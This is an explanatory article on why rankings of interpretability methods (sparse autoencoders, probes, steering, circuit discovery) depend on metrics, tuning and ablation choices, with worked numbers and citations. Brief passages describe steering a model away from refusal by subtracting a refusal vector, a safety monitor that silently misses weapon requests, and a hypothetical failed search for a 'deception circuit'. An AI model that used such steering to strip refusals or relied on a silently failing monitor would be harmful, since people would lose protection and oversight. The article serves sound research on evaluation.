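# Fair comparison of interpretability methods when results depend on metrics and tuning

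## What a comparison of interpretability methods consists of

Interpretability research tries to find out what a neural network has learned and how it turns an input into an output. Engineers write the training procedure, but training sets the network's internal numbers, often billions of them, and leaves no record of what they mean. Much of the current work concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots, which predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. A paper that introduces a new interpretability method usually compares it with older ones and ranks them. The ranking depends partly on the methods and partly on which network the researchers studied, which texts they ran through it, how long they spent adjusting each method, and what they counted as success.

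### Inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Activations are the numbers the network computes along the way for one input, unlike the weights, which are fixed once training ends.

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the information at each token separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its own output to it:

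stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

This running total is the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, credits *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) with the picture of the stream as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. The picture is useful because researchers can split a sum into its parts. The stream at layer 12, for example, equals the starting vector plus everything the layers up to that point have added. The picture also gives researchers an obvious place to look or intervene.

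Looking at single numbers in the stream rarely helps, because one number often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation, still a hypothesis for large models, is that a model represents more features than its vector has numbers, so features have to share numbers. A feature is a property the model is thought to represent, such as "this text is in French".

### Four kinds of method

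A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer vector z in which nearly every entry is zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from z. The standard version, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, write it down, comes to three lines (the letters are simplified here):

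z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

E, D, b and c are learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is a latent, with an activation (its value on the current input) and a direction (its column in D). The first term of the loss penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises the total activation of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how much reconstruction accuracy the SAE gives up for this. Developers hope that each latent will match one feature, but the loss doesn't measure whether it does, so someone has to look afterwards at the texts on which a latent is active and propose a description. An SAE could also lower the second term without switching off any latents, by shrinking all its activations and lengthening the directions to compensate. Developers usually prevent this by fixing the length of every direction.

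A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a labelled property. A linear probe multiplies the activation vector by learned weights, adds a constant and converts the result into a prediction. Unlike an SAE, a probe needs labelled examples and detects only the property its builder chose beforehand. High accuracy means that the activations contain information about the property, though the model may not use that information in later layers.

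Steering changes a model's activations while it runs to change its output. The usual form adds a vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to the residual stream at one layer. One common way to get v is to take the average activations over prompts that the model refuses and subtract the average over prompts that it answers. Adding v pushes the model towards refusal, and subtracting it pushes the model towards compliance. Steering succeeds if the model's behaviour changes, and the experimenter has to pick α.

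Circuit discovery looks for a circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a task. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) includes in its benchmark one heavily studied task, which uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the right continuation is "Mary". To see whether a component matters, researchers ablate it, replacing its activation with another value (zero, an average, or the value it takes on a different input) to remove its information. If the model's preference for "Mary" falls sharply, the component stays in the circuit. Testing every connection this way takes one run of the model per connection. Faster methods estimate all the effects at once from two forward runs and one backward pass, but the approximation can miss interactions. Researchers usually check the finished circuit by ablating everything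 outside it and seeing whether the circuit still does the task.

These tools overlap more than their descriptions suggest. A latent's direction, a probe's weights and a difference of averages can all serve as the vector v in steering. Methods built for different purposes can therefore be used for the same task, though each is usually scored by its own metric. Barez and colleagues list these differing metrics among the reasons the field struggles to measure progress: developers judge SAEs by reconstruction and sparsity, circuits by how much behaviour they recover, and steering vectors by how much they change the output.

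### Why there is no answer key

No one has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers can't compare two SAEs by counting how many each has found. Instead they use proxy metrics, which are easy to compute and which they assume reflect the quality that matters. For SAEs, the usual two are sparsity (how few latents fire) and fidelity (how well the reconstruction can replace the original activations).

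A proxy can completely fail to measure its target. As an extreme case, Karvonen and colleagues describe an SAE with unlimited latents, only one of which may fire at a time. In theory, it could reconstruct every activation vector perfectly by giving each one its own latent. This SAE would be a lookup table that gets the best possible scores for sparsity and reconstruction but provides no insight into the model.

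There may also be no single right answer. When feature directions overlap heavily, which Barez and colleagues think likely in large language models, different sparse combinations of them can produce the same activation vector. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) raises the same problem for causal methods. Large networks contain redundant pathways, each sufficient for the same behaviour, so several incompatible circuits can pass the same test. Two methods may then disagree without either being wrong, and a metric that ranks one above the other reflects a preference among explanations.

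One way around the lack of a known correct explanation is to build systems that have one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls for more networks with known explanations, and for standard baselines to go with them. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to contain a known circuit for the Mary-and-John task, which let them check directly which connections each method had recovered. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used artificial activations that mix 16,384 known feature directions. Such tests can expose a bad metric, but they are weaker grounds for recommending a method, because it may do well on artificial activations for reasons that do not carry over to a real model. Artificial activations also contain no text, so they cannot be used to test any score that depends on describing a latent in words.

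### The chain of choices

It helps to write a comparison out as a sequence of decisions, each of which feeds the next.

1. Method. The researchers decide which methods enter, in which version, and whether something simple and established stands beside them as a baseline.
2. Settings. Every method has dials: λ and the number of latents for an SAE, the strength α for steering, the cut-off below which a connection drops out of a circuit. Someone chose the values, after some number of attempts.
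3. Model and layer. The model has to be able to do the task. In the tests by Mueller and colleagues, GPT-2 Small, an older and much smaller model, got 92% of the Mary-and-John sentences right but only 6% of a set of multiple-choice questions about colours. A circuit for the second task in that model would explain a skill it lacks.
4. Data. This covers the texts for training the method and the texts for testing it. For circuits it also covers the altered inputs that supply replacement activations. If the altered sentence swaps one of the names for a random one, the task under study becomes choosing the right name over a random name, which is narrower than producing the right name.
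5. Metric. Reconstruction, detection accuracy, change in output and readability to a human are all defensible, and they are different quantities.
6. Aggregation. One method may produce thousands of scores, one per latent, task or random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a run). An average, a median and a worst case summarise them differently.
7. Ranking. Somebody decides how large a gap has to be before one method counts as better.

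Papers tend to name the method in the title and report the result in the abstract. A comparison is fair to the extent that the difference in results comes from the difference between the methods, and not from some other part of the comparison that favoured one of them. Treating the methods equally does not guarantee this, because identical settings can still suit one better than the other. For instance, a value of λ that works well for one SAE design may work badly for another.

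### Reliability and validity

A metric can lack reliability or validity, two terms from measurement theory, which developed in psychology, education and political science. A reliable metric gives the same result when irrelevant details change, and a valid one measures the quality it is used for.

A bathroom scale that reads 90.1, 90.0 and 90.1 kilograms when the same person steps on it three times in a minute is reliable, and it is probably also a valid measure of weight. If a sports club uses the scale to rank applicants by fitness, lightest first, the readings are just as repeatable, but a muscular rower ranks below a thin smoker. More careful weighing will not help, because the problem is using weight as a stand-in for fitness. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges of text, accordingly treats validity as a matter of degree that depends on context.

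Reliability is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from stable differences between the things measured. If half the variation in a set of SAE scores is noise, the reliability is 0.5. Calculating it takes repeated measurements but no answer key, which is one reason researchers can test reliability on real language models but mostly have to test validity indirectly. For this reason, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) study only the reliability of interpretability scores in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, treating it as a precondition for any claim about validity. A reliable score can still be worthless, since, as Chanin points out, an arbitrary but repeatable function of an SAE's latents would pass every test of consistency.

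### The same two methods, different winners

The numbers below are invented. A team trains one SAE of each of two designs, A and B, on layer 12 of a model and uses single latents to detect four properties in web text: French, medical advice, sarcasm, and requests for help with building a weapon. Guessing would score 0.50. Design A scores 0.90, 0.92, 0.88 and 0.50 on the four properties, an average of 0.80. Design B scores 0.79, 0.77, 0.80 and 0.76, an average of 0.78. Each later row of the table changes one part of this comparison and keeps the rest the same.

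| Link changed | New choice | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Average accuracy, layer 12, web text | 0.80 | 0.78 | A |
| Settings | Twice as many active latents | 0.79 | 0.84 | B |
| Layer | Layer 20 | 0.76 | 0.71 | A |
| Data | Chat logs | 0.69 | 0.75 | B |
| Metric | Share of outputs that steering changes as intended | 0.31 | 0.44 | B |
| Aggregation | Lowest of the four accuracies | 0.50 | 0.76 | B |
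| Ranking | Gaps under 0.035 count as ties | 0.80 | 0.78 | Neither |

The cut-off in the last row comes from a test of this kind, detection with a single latent, which Chanin ran five times on one unchanged SAE with different random seeds. Two single-run scores had to differ by about 0.035 to be distinguishable from noise at the usual 95% level. If a paper reported only the first row of the table, a rerun might reverse the win it reported.

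Some of the other reversals may reflect real differences between the methods. If B is better on chat logs and A on web text, the comparison should recommend each for the text it suits. Van der Ben and colleagues allow for this in their own data, since a latent may score well on one body of text and badly on another because it responds to something that occurs only in the first. But they also found poor agreement between two general collections of web text, where specialisation is a much less convincing explanation. Across all the metrics and both models in their study, choices in the scoring procedure accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design of the SAE did.

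Changing the metric has reversed real rankings too. Karvonen and colleagues found that the Matryoshka SAE did slightly worse than its rivals on the usual proxy metrics but substantially better on tests of whether separate concepts get separate latents.

### What a wrong ranking costs

Poor comparisons also misdirect research. Most new SAE designs are small changes to existing ones, and later work builds on whichever variant scored best. According to Chanin, when the metric is poor, researchers put effort into changes that only look like improvements and overlook real ones. This work can take considerable compute. Barez and colleagues cite about 3,844 H100 GPU-hours to train one set of cross-layer transcoders, relatives of the SAE that span all of a model's layers, for a model with nine billion parameters. That is little compared with training a leading model but a lot for an academic group,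 which then cannot use that compute for other safety work.

A comparison can also cause harm when someone relies on the winner. Suppose a company picks design A from the first row of the table and uses it to screen conversations for weapon requests. Design A does no better than chance on that property, but its average of 0.80 hides this. The company would get no sign of the failure, because a latent that wrongly stays inactive on a dangerous request looks the same as one that is correctly inactive on a harmless request. Barez and colleagues regard such false confidence as perhaps the most insidious risk of the approach. Their examples are hypothetical. In one, a team finds no "deception circuit" after examining 30% of a model's computation and concludes that the model is safe. The evidence for misdirected research is currently stronger than the evidence for harm in deployment, though a monitor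 that fails undetected would also leave little evidence.

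## Measuring sparsity and reconstruction

A paper that proposes a new SAE design usually compares it with older designs on sparsity and fidelity. Researchers calculate both in several ways, and their choice can determine which SAE scores better.

### L0 and L1

L0 is the number of latents with a non-zero activation on a given input, and L1 is the sum of the absolute activations. Papers usually report the average over many tokens. The two metrics can rank the same activations differently. For example, an SAE with four latents might produce the activations (3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) on one input and (2, 2, 0, 0) on another. The first vector has an L1 of 3.3 and an L0 of 4, while the second has an L1 of 4 and an L0 of 2, so the first is sparser by L1 but less sparse by L0.

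L0 counts an activation of 0.1 the same as an activation of 3, which makes sense if a person has to look up every active latent to read the explanation. L1 gives small activations almost no weight, which makes sense if they barely affect the reconstruction.

L1 also depends on the scale of the activations. If we halve the paired vector to (1, 1, 0, 0) and double the decoder weights, the reconstruction stays the same because each activation times its direction is unchanged. L0 is still 2, but L1 drops from 4 to 2. The L1 values of two SAEs are comparable only if both fix the length of their directions in the same way. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, instead multiplies each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction, so the halving and doubling cancel.

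Training with an L1 penalty also makes the activations too small. Suppose one latent has a direction of length 1 and its activation z should be 2. The SAE minimises (2 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 2 − λ/2, so a λ of 0.4 gives 1.8. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) favours the TopK design partly because it avoids this shrinkage. TopK keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no L1 penalty and the developer chooses L0 directly.

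L0 has a different weakness, which is that it counts a tiny value as much as a large one. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in the signal-processing paper *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, reject it for noisy data for this reason. If noise turns each of the two zeros in the paired vector into 0.001, L0 rises from 2 to 4, while L1 rises only from 4 to 4.002. Counting only activations above some threshold fixes this, but then the result depends on the threshold. SAEs mostly avoid the problem because ReLU and TopK produce exact zeros.

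### Hoyer and Gini

The Hoyer and Gini measures ignore the size of the activations and look at how unevenly the total is spread over the latents. For N activations c₁ to c_N, none of them negative:

Hoyer = (√N − L1/L2) / (√N − 1)

L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared activations. Hoyer is 0 when all activations are equal and 1 when only one is non-zero. The Gini index, better known as a measure of inequality of wealth, needs the activations in order from smallest to largest:

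Gini = 1 − 2 Σ (c_k / L1) × (N − k + ½) / N

It is 0 when all activations are equal and comes close to 1 when one latent out of very many has the whole total.

Hurley and Rickard compared fifteen measures against six requirements, four of which come from the study of wealth. Moving some activation from a larger entry to a smaller one, or adding the same amount to every entry, should lower sparsity. Multiplying all entries by a constant or duplicating the whole vector should not change it. Letting one entry grow without limit or appending zeros should raise it. Only Gini met all six requirements. L1 fails on multiplication, as the halving example shows. L0 fails on transfers, because going from (3, 1, 0, 0) to (2, 2, 0, 0) leaves it at 2. Hoyer fails only on duplication. Duplicating the paired vector lowers Hoyer from 0.59 to 0.45, while Gini stays at 0.50. *Quick and Consistent Sparsity Estimation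 for Streaming Images with Noise* (2023) treats this failure as mild for long vectors and uses Hoyer because Gini is slower to compute.

The requirement about appended zeros is a problem for SAEs, though. Adding four dead latents (latents that never fire) to the paired vector raises Gini from 0.50 to 0.75 and Hoyer from 0.59 to 0.77, although the explanation of the input is the same. Dead latents are common, and Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died when they did nothing to prevent it. Gini and Hoyer would thus score an SAE as sparser for having a large dictionary that it doesn't use. L0 does not change when zeros are added, so it is safer than Gini or Hoyer for comparing SAEs of different widths.

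### Description length

L0 has the opposite weakness, since it puts no price on width at all. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose counting bits. Imagine sending a model's activations to someone who already has the SAE's decoder. For each token the sender has to say which latents are active and how strongly. With a dictionary of D latents and B bits for each activation value, this takes at most about

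description length = L0 × (B + log₂ D)

where log₂ D is the cost of naming one latent. Their example is an SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active on an average token. At 7 bits per value it needs 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the model's 768 activations directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits.

The lookup table is at the other extreme, with one latent for every possible text. For texts of 128 tokens, the formula gives roughly 2,006 bits. The paper reports 13,993, the result of multiplying B by log₂ D instead of adding them, but the lookup table needs more bits than the ordinary SAE either way. The comparison slightly favors the SAE because it loses 7% of the variance in the activations, while the other two codes lose none.

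Doubling the dictionary adds one bit for every active latent. In the GPT-2 example, an SAE with 50,000 latents would need about 62 active latents instead of 65 to keep the total number of bits the same.

| Measure | Peaked (3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | Paired (2, 2, 0, 0) | Sparser |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 4 | 2 | Paired |
| L1 | 3.3 | 4 | Peaked |
| Hoyer (higher is sparser) | 0.90 | 0.59 | Peaked |
| Gini (higher is sparser) | 0.66 | 0.50 | Peaked |
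| Description length, 7 bits per value | 36 bits | 18 bits | Paired |

L0 and description length can also rank SAEs differently. The clearest case is feature splitting, where an SAE replaces one general latent with several specific ones. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider two features that are each either present or absent. An SAE can give each feature its own latent, or it can use three latents, for "only the first", "only the second" and "both", of which at most one is ever active. Splitting lowers L0 because an input with both features activates one latent instead of two.

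Suppose two features are each present on 10% of inputs, independently of each other. Splitting lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19, but it raises the number of bits needed to specify which latents are on (the sum of their entropies) from 0.938 to 0.954. The description is therefore shorter without splitting. If the features occur together on 8% of inputs instead of 1%, splitting lowers the number of bits to 0.685, and a separate latent for the combination is worth having.

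They also trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits, choosing settings that all gave the same reconstruction error. Wide SAEs with a low L0 learned latents that looked like whole digits from the dataset, and narrow ones with a high L0 learned small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes that several digits share. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small image dataset, and the judgement that strokes are the right latents to learn was made by looking at them.

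### From squared error to lost predictions

The simplest measure of fidelity is the mean squared error, the average of ‖x − x̂‖² over many activation vectors x and their reconstructions x̂. It depends on scale, since doubling every activation quadruples it. Researchers therefore usually divide it by the error of a trivial reconstruction that always outputs the average activation. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the explained variance:

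explained variance = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of x)

With an error of 30 and a variance of 150, the fraction of variance explained is 1 − 30/150 = 0.80. An SAE can score well on this measure and still learn the wrong latents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three SAE designs explained 67% to 73% of the variance in artificial activations but recovered almost none of the true features.

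Squared error also treats all parts of an activation vector alike, though the model's later layers may ignore a large component and depend heavily on a small one. For this reason researchers also splice the reconstruction into the running model and look at its predictions. One way to score the change is the KL divergence. If the original model gives the possible next tokens probabilities p, and the model with the reconstruction gives them probabilities q, then

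KL = Σ p ln(p/q)

The KL divergence is zero when the original model and the reconstruction give identical probabilities. If the original model gives "Mary" 0.8 and "John" 0.2, and the reconstruction changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, the KL divergence is about 0.09.

The more common choice is the model's cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln(probability of the token that actually came next). Errors can cancel in this average. If the reconstruction lowers the probability of the correct token from 0.8 to 0.6 in one place and raises it from 0.6 to 0.8 in another, the average loss is unchanged, even though the KL divergence is positive in both places.

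A loss is hard to judge by itself, so papers convert it into the share of loss recovered:

loss recovered = (H* − H0) / (H_orig − H0)

H_orig is the original model's loss, H* is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activations, and H0 is the loss after ablating the activations, usually by setting them to zero. With zero ablation, an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0% and a perfect one scores 100% (*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024).

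The score depends heavily on H0. Let H_orig be 3.0 and H* be 3.3. If zero ablation raises the loss to 12, loss recovered is 8.7/9, or 96.7%. If a milder ablation, such as replacing each activation with its average, raises the loss only to 7, the same SAE scores 3.7/4, or 92.5%. Setting the residual stream to zero damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction is a large improvement. Gao and colleagues reported 98.2% loss recovered for an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, but estimated that GPT-4 with that SAE inserted predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

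Changing H0 can't reverse the order of two SAEs at the same layer of the same model, because it rescales both scores in the same way. But differences in H0 can reverse the order of SAEs from different layers or models. Suppose zero ablation at another layer raises the loss only to 5, and an SAE there has an H* of 3.2. This SAE damages the model less than the one with an H* of 3.3, but it scores 90% while the other scores 96.7%. Reporting the plain increase in loss, H* − H_orig, avoids this problem and requires no extra measurements.

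### The sparsity-fidelity curve

Allowing more active latents nearly always improves the reconstruction. If one SAE explains 78% of the variance with an L0 of 40 and another explains 83% with an L0 of 80, we can't tell from these results alone which design is better. Researchers therefore train each design several times with different values of λ or k and plot fidelity against L0. The design with the higher curve reconstructs better for the same number of active latents. Circuit researchers similarly plot faithfulness against circuit size.

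Comparing two designs at equal L0 takes extra work when only one lets the developer set L0. With an L1 penalty, the developer sets λ and finds out the L0 afterwards. Gao and colleagues estimated the missing values by interpolating between the SAEs they had trained. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, adjusted the penalty automatically during training until each SAE reached its target L0. Karvonen and colleagues advise comparing designs across L0 values from 20 to 200, because many scores besides fidelity also vary with L0. Otherwise, a new design could look better just because it ended up at a favourable L0.

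### Training on the model's output

The choice of fidelity measure can also decide the result, and end-to-end SAEs are the standard example. An ordinary SAE, which Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) call local in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, minimises the squared error at its own layer plus an L1 penalty. Their end-to-end SAE keeps the L1 penalty but replaces the squared error with the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and its predictions with the reconstruction in place. The model's own weights stay fixed.

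The end-to-end SAEs did much better than the local SAEs on the model's loss. At layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, they raised the loss less than 45% as much as local SAEs with the same L0. When matched on a loss increase of about 0.145 instead, the end-to-end SAE needed 27.5 active latents per token and the local SAE needed 69.4. However, the end-to-end SAE had much higher squared error in the following layers.

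The disagreement matters because a model can reach the same output in more than one way. Braun and colleagues found that two end-to-end SAEs trained from different random seeds learned quite different latents, while two local SAEs learned similar ones. Matching the output evidently did not determine a single set of features. They therefore trained a third version that also minimises the squared error at all later layers. It needed 36.8 active latents for a loss increase of 0.125. Its activations in later layers stayed close to those of the local SAE, and its latents were similar across seeds.

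One objection is that the end-to-end SAE won on a measure very close to the one it was trained on. Braun and colleagues answer that an explanation is meant to explain the model's performance, so it is fine to optimise for that directly. This answer is weak for the plain end-to-end SAE, because its latents depended so much on the seed, but stronger for the third version, whose latents were at least as easy to describe in words as the local SAE's. Braun and colleagues also checked whether the local SAEs lost because they lacked resources, but neither doubling the training data nor enlarging the dictionary by two thirds made a noticeable difference.

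Karvonen later showed that much of the gain takes little extra compute. The SAE trains on squared error as usual, then on squared error and KL divergence together for the last 25 million tokens. This closed 20% to 50% of the gap between the loss with the reconstruction and the original loss. Several other quick fixes gave similar gains, and combining them added little, which suggests that local SAEs share one easily corrected error. If so, part of the end-to-end SAE's lead on the curve comes from correcting this error and is weak evidence that it has found better features. On other tests, the added KL training had mixed effects. For SAEs with an L1 penalty, single latents became better at detecting concepts, but ablating latents became less effective at removing an unwanted correlation.

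Karvonen's curves also cross. On Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, full end-to-end training beat the short finish at k = 20. At k = 40, 80 and 160, the short finish matched or beat end-to-end training, and at 160 even training on squared error alone matched or slightly beat it. Testing only at k = 20 would therefore have favored a different method than testing only at k = 160. The short finish had not fully converged at k = 20, so more data or a different learning rate might move the crossing or remove it. When curves cross, averaging over them does not help much, because the winner depends on the range of L0 averaged. Reporting the range over which each design leads is more informative.

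### Dictionary width and always-on latents

At equal L0, an SAE with a larger dictionary is less constrained, because it has more latents to choose from and can pick a set that fits each input more closely. Gao and colleagues therefore call it unfair to compare squared errors across dictionary sizes. Description length gives a rough measure of this advantage. At an L0 of 80 and 7 bits per value, an SAE with 16,384 latents uses 1,680 bits per token, and one with 65,536 latents uses 1,840.

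But a wider dictionary does not guarantee a better score. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs of about these two sizes on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, at an L0 of 80 and 160. On attention layer outputs, the larger SAEs preserved the model's performance less reliably than the smaller ones at the same L0, and at one early layer they explained unusually little variance. He, Wang and colleagues suspect that the larger dictionaries split stable features into inconsistent pieces. They did not test this, and training difficulties could produce the same pattern.

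The number of latents that ever fire also matters, because two SAEs with the same nominal width can differ in it. In the comparison by Braun and colleagues, all three SAEs started with 46,080 latents, but about 26,000 remained in use in the local SAE, 22,000 in the end-to-end SAE and 15,000 in the third version.

Latents that are active on almost every token distort the match less visibly. Average L0 is the sum of the latents' firing rates. An SAE with 5,000 latents that each fire on 1% of tokens has an L0 of 50, and so does an SAE with ten latents that always fire and 4,000 that each fire on 1% of tokens. But on an average token, only 40 of the second SAE's active latents distinguish that token from others. Its ten permanent latents may still improve the reconstruction by capturing variation that all tokens share. Karvonen and colleagues list uninterpretable high-frequency latents among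 the problems that the curve can miss. Publishing the distribution of firing rates next to L0 would expose them.

The problem gets worse as L0 approaches the length of the activation vector. GPT-2 Small's vectors have 768 numbers, and when Gao and colleagues set L0 to 512, many latents fired very densely and the SAEs got worse at detecting known features. Short descriptions of these latents still scored well, at least for a small dictionary, because a latent that nearly always fires is easy to predict.

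### When L0 itself is wrong

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that the choice of L0 matters even when both designs have the same value. If an SAE is limited to fewer latents than the number of features a model activation contains on average, it will learn the wrong features.

Their smallest example has two perpendicular features, f₁ and f₂, each with strength 1 when present. f₁ appears alone on 40% of inputs, both appear on 40%, and neither appears on 20%. The SAE can use only one latent at a time. If that latent points along f₁, the SAE reconstructs f₁ alone perfectly but misses f₂ when both appear, giving a squared error of 1. The average error is 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. If the latent instead tilts towards f₂ and points along 0.6 f₁ + 0.4 f₂, the error rises to 0.308 on f₁ alone but falls to 0.077 when both appear. The average is then 0.4 × 0.308 + 0.4 × 0.077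 = 0.154, less than half the error of the correct latent, even though the tilted latent matches neither feature.

The same thing happened when they trained SAEs on artificial activations with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. With L0 set to 11, the SAE learned all 50 features. With L0 set to 5, every latent mixed features, and the mean squared error was 2.73. They then built an SAE by hand from the correct directions and limited it to the same L0 of 5, and its error was 4.88. The correct dictionary therefore scores worse than a wrong one on a sparsity-fidelity plot at an L0 of 5, and they found the same at other values below 11. With L0 too high, at 18, the SAE also mixed features, but many of its latents remained correct.

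Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that training pushes an SAE away from the correct dictionary whenever some inputs contain more active features than the SAE may use. The proof covers SAEs without bias terms (the constants b and c in the standard SAE). The SAEs they trained did have biases, and in these the mixing disappeared when the features were uncorrelated, probably because a bias can supply the average contribution of whatever the SAE leaves out. Correlation between features therefore seems to matter more in practice than the proof suggests. But features in language are rarely independent, so a low L0 is still likely to cause mixing. Negative correlations cause it too. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter", since the two seldom occur together.

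Nobody knows how many features are active in real models, and the evidence is indirect. One study trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Meta's small Llama-3.2-1B at many values of L0, then tested how well a few latents could detect labelled concepts in over 100 datasets. Detection peaked at an L0 of around 200, whereas most of the public SAEs the study surveyed had an L0 below 100.

They also propose a way to check L0 without labels, using the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. If many latents contain a bit of the same feature, their directions point partly the same way and this average rises. The average was lowest at the true L0 on the artificial activations, but it was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, so they recommend it mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. They note that description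 length cannot identify the right L0 for a given width, because it only works for comparing SAEs that reconstruct about equally well.

The evidence against a very low L0 is strong and includes a proof, a controlled experiment and worse detection in real models. The figure of 200 is much less certain, because it comes from one kind of test on a few layers of two small models, and the best value differs on other tests. Gao and colleagues found that raising L0 made latents harder to describe with simple token patterns but made the effects of ablating single latents more concentrated.

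If there is a right L0, it also differs between SAEs, which undermines comparing them at equal L0. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 latents for their 50 features, the best L0 was about 7.6 instead of 11, because a narrow SAE should learn only the most frequent features. Comparing a narrow and a wide SAE at an L0 of 11 would therefore be unfair. JumpReLU SAEs, in which every latent learns its own activation threshold, also handled a high L0 much better than BatchTopK SAEs, which apply a single threshold to all latents. A fairer comparison would report results for each SAE design over a range of L0 values and at its own best L0, chosen by some score other than reconstruction error.

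Even at a suitable L0, an SAE can reconstruct activations well and still match the true features poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose their latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits what the previous ones left unexplained. In the artificial activations of *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that this design explained the most variance but matched the true features poorly, while Matryoshka SAEs did the reverse. When they packed the same features into vectors with fewer dimensions, so that the feature directions overlapped more, the Matching Pursuit SAEs explained even more of the variance and matched the features less well. Their flexible way of choosing latents apparently let them use accidental overlaps between features to improve the reconstruction.

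### Recent papers that rely on the curve

Papers still introduce new SAEs with fidelity at a given L0 as the main evidence. He and colleagues evaluate their Qwen3 SAEs by explained variance and by the change in the model's loss, and include one steering demonstration. Averaged over layers, raising L0 from 80 to 160 made little difference to explained variance but generally improved the loss, so the two measures support different choices of L0. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which proposes SAEs with fewer learned parameters, uses loss recovered from zero ablation throughout as its check on the model's behaviour.

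Loss recovered depends only on the reconstruction x̂, so two SAEs that produce the same x̂ get the same score, even if the latents of one match real features and the latents of the other are mixtures. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025), a paper on SAEs made of several specialised parts, takes a high score to show that an SAE has captured the features most important to the model's predictions, but the score can't support that conclusion. A low score does show that something important is missing, which is why Karvonen and colleagues call the curve necessary but not sufficient.

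Loss recovered may also be too close to its maximum in current SAEs to distinguish them. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports eight baseline runs with the same data budget, whose loss recovered ranges only from 0.951 to 0.970. Their L0 ranges from 118 to 410, and their scores for removing an unwanted correlation by ablating 20 latents range from −0.271 to 0.204. Choosing the run with the highest loss recovered would have meant choosing the one with the lowest removal score. The runs differ in more than one respect, however, so they do not show that better reconstruction causes worse removal.

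## Causal tests of circuits and features

The loss recovered metric measures how well an SAE's reconstruction can replace one layer's activations. The corresponding test for a circuit ablates everything outside the circuit and measures the share of the model's behaviour that remains, which is called the circuit's faithfulness.

For the Mary-and-John task, researchers usually measure behaviour by the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before turning the scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". If the full model has a logit difference of 4 and the circuit alone has 3, the circuit's faithfulness is 3/4, or 75%. Faithfulness can exceed 100% because models also contain components that lower the score of the right answer, and a circuit without them can have a larger logit difference than the full model. Faithfulness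 is negative if the circuit gives "John" a higher score than "Mary".

### Six choices in an ablation

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) break an ablation down into six choices. They compare seven earlier studies, no two of which made the same six choices.

| Choice | Main options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, attention heads and MLPs, single neurons, SAE latents |
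| Component | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output |
| Ablation value | Zero, noise, a mean, or the value from another input |
| Token positions | All positions alike, or only those the circuit names |
| Direction | Destroy the normal signal, or restore it in an altered input |
| Set | Ablate the circuit, or everything outside it |

A test's precision depends on whether it targets nodes, edges or paths. Ablating a node changes its output for every later component that reads it, while ablating an edge changes it for only one reader. If a circuit consists of specific edges, a test that keeps all outgoing connections of its nodes is too lenient. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that the circuit can then use connections that the discovery method never identified. Testing whole paths is stricter, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.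 Causal scrubbing, the best-known test of this kind, also checks the claimed role of each component. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation instead, after early tests in which even one condition of causal scrubbing was much harder to satisfy.

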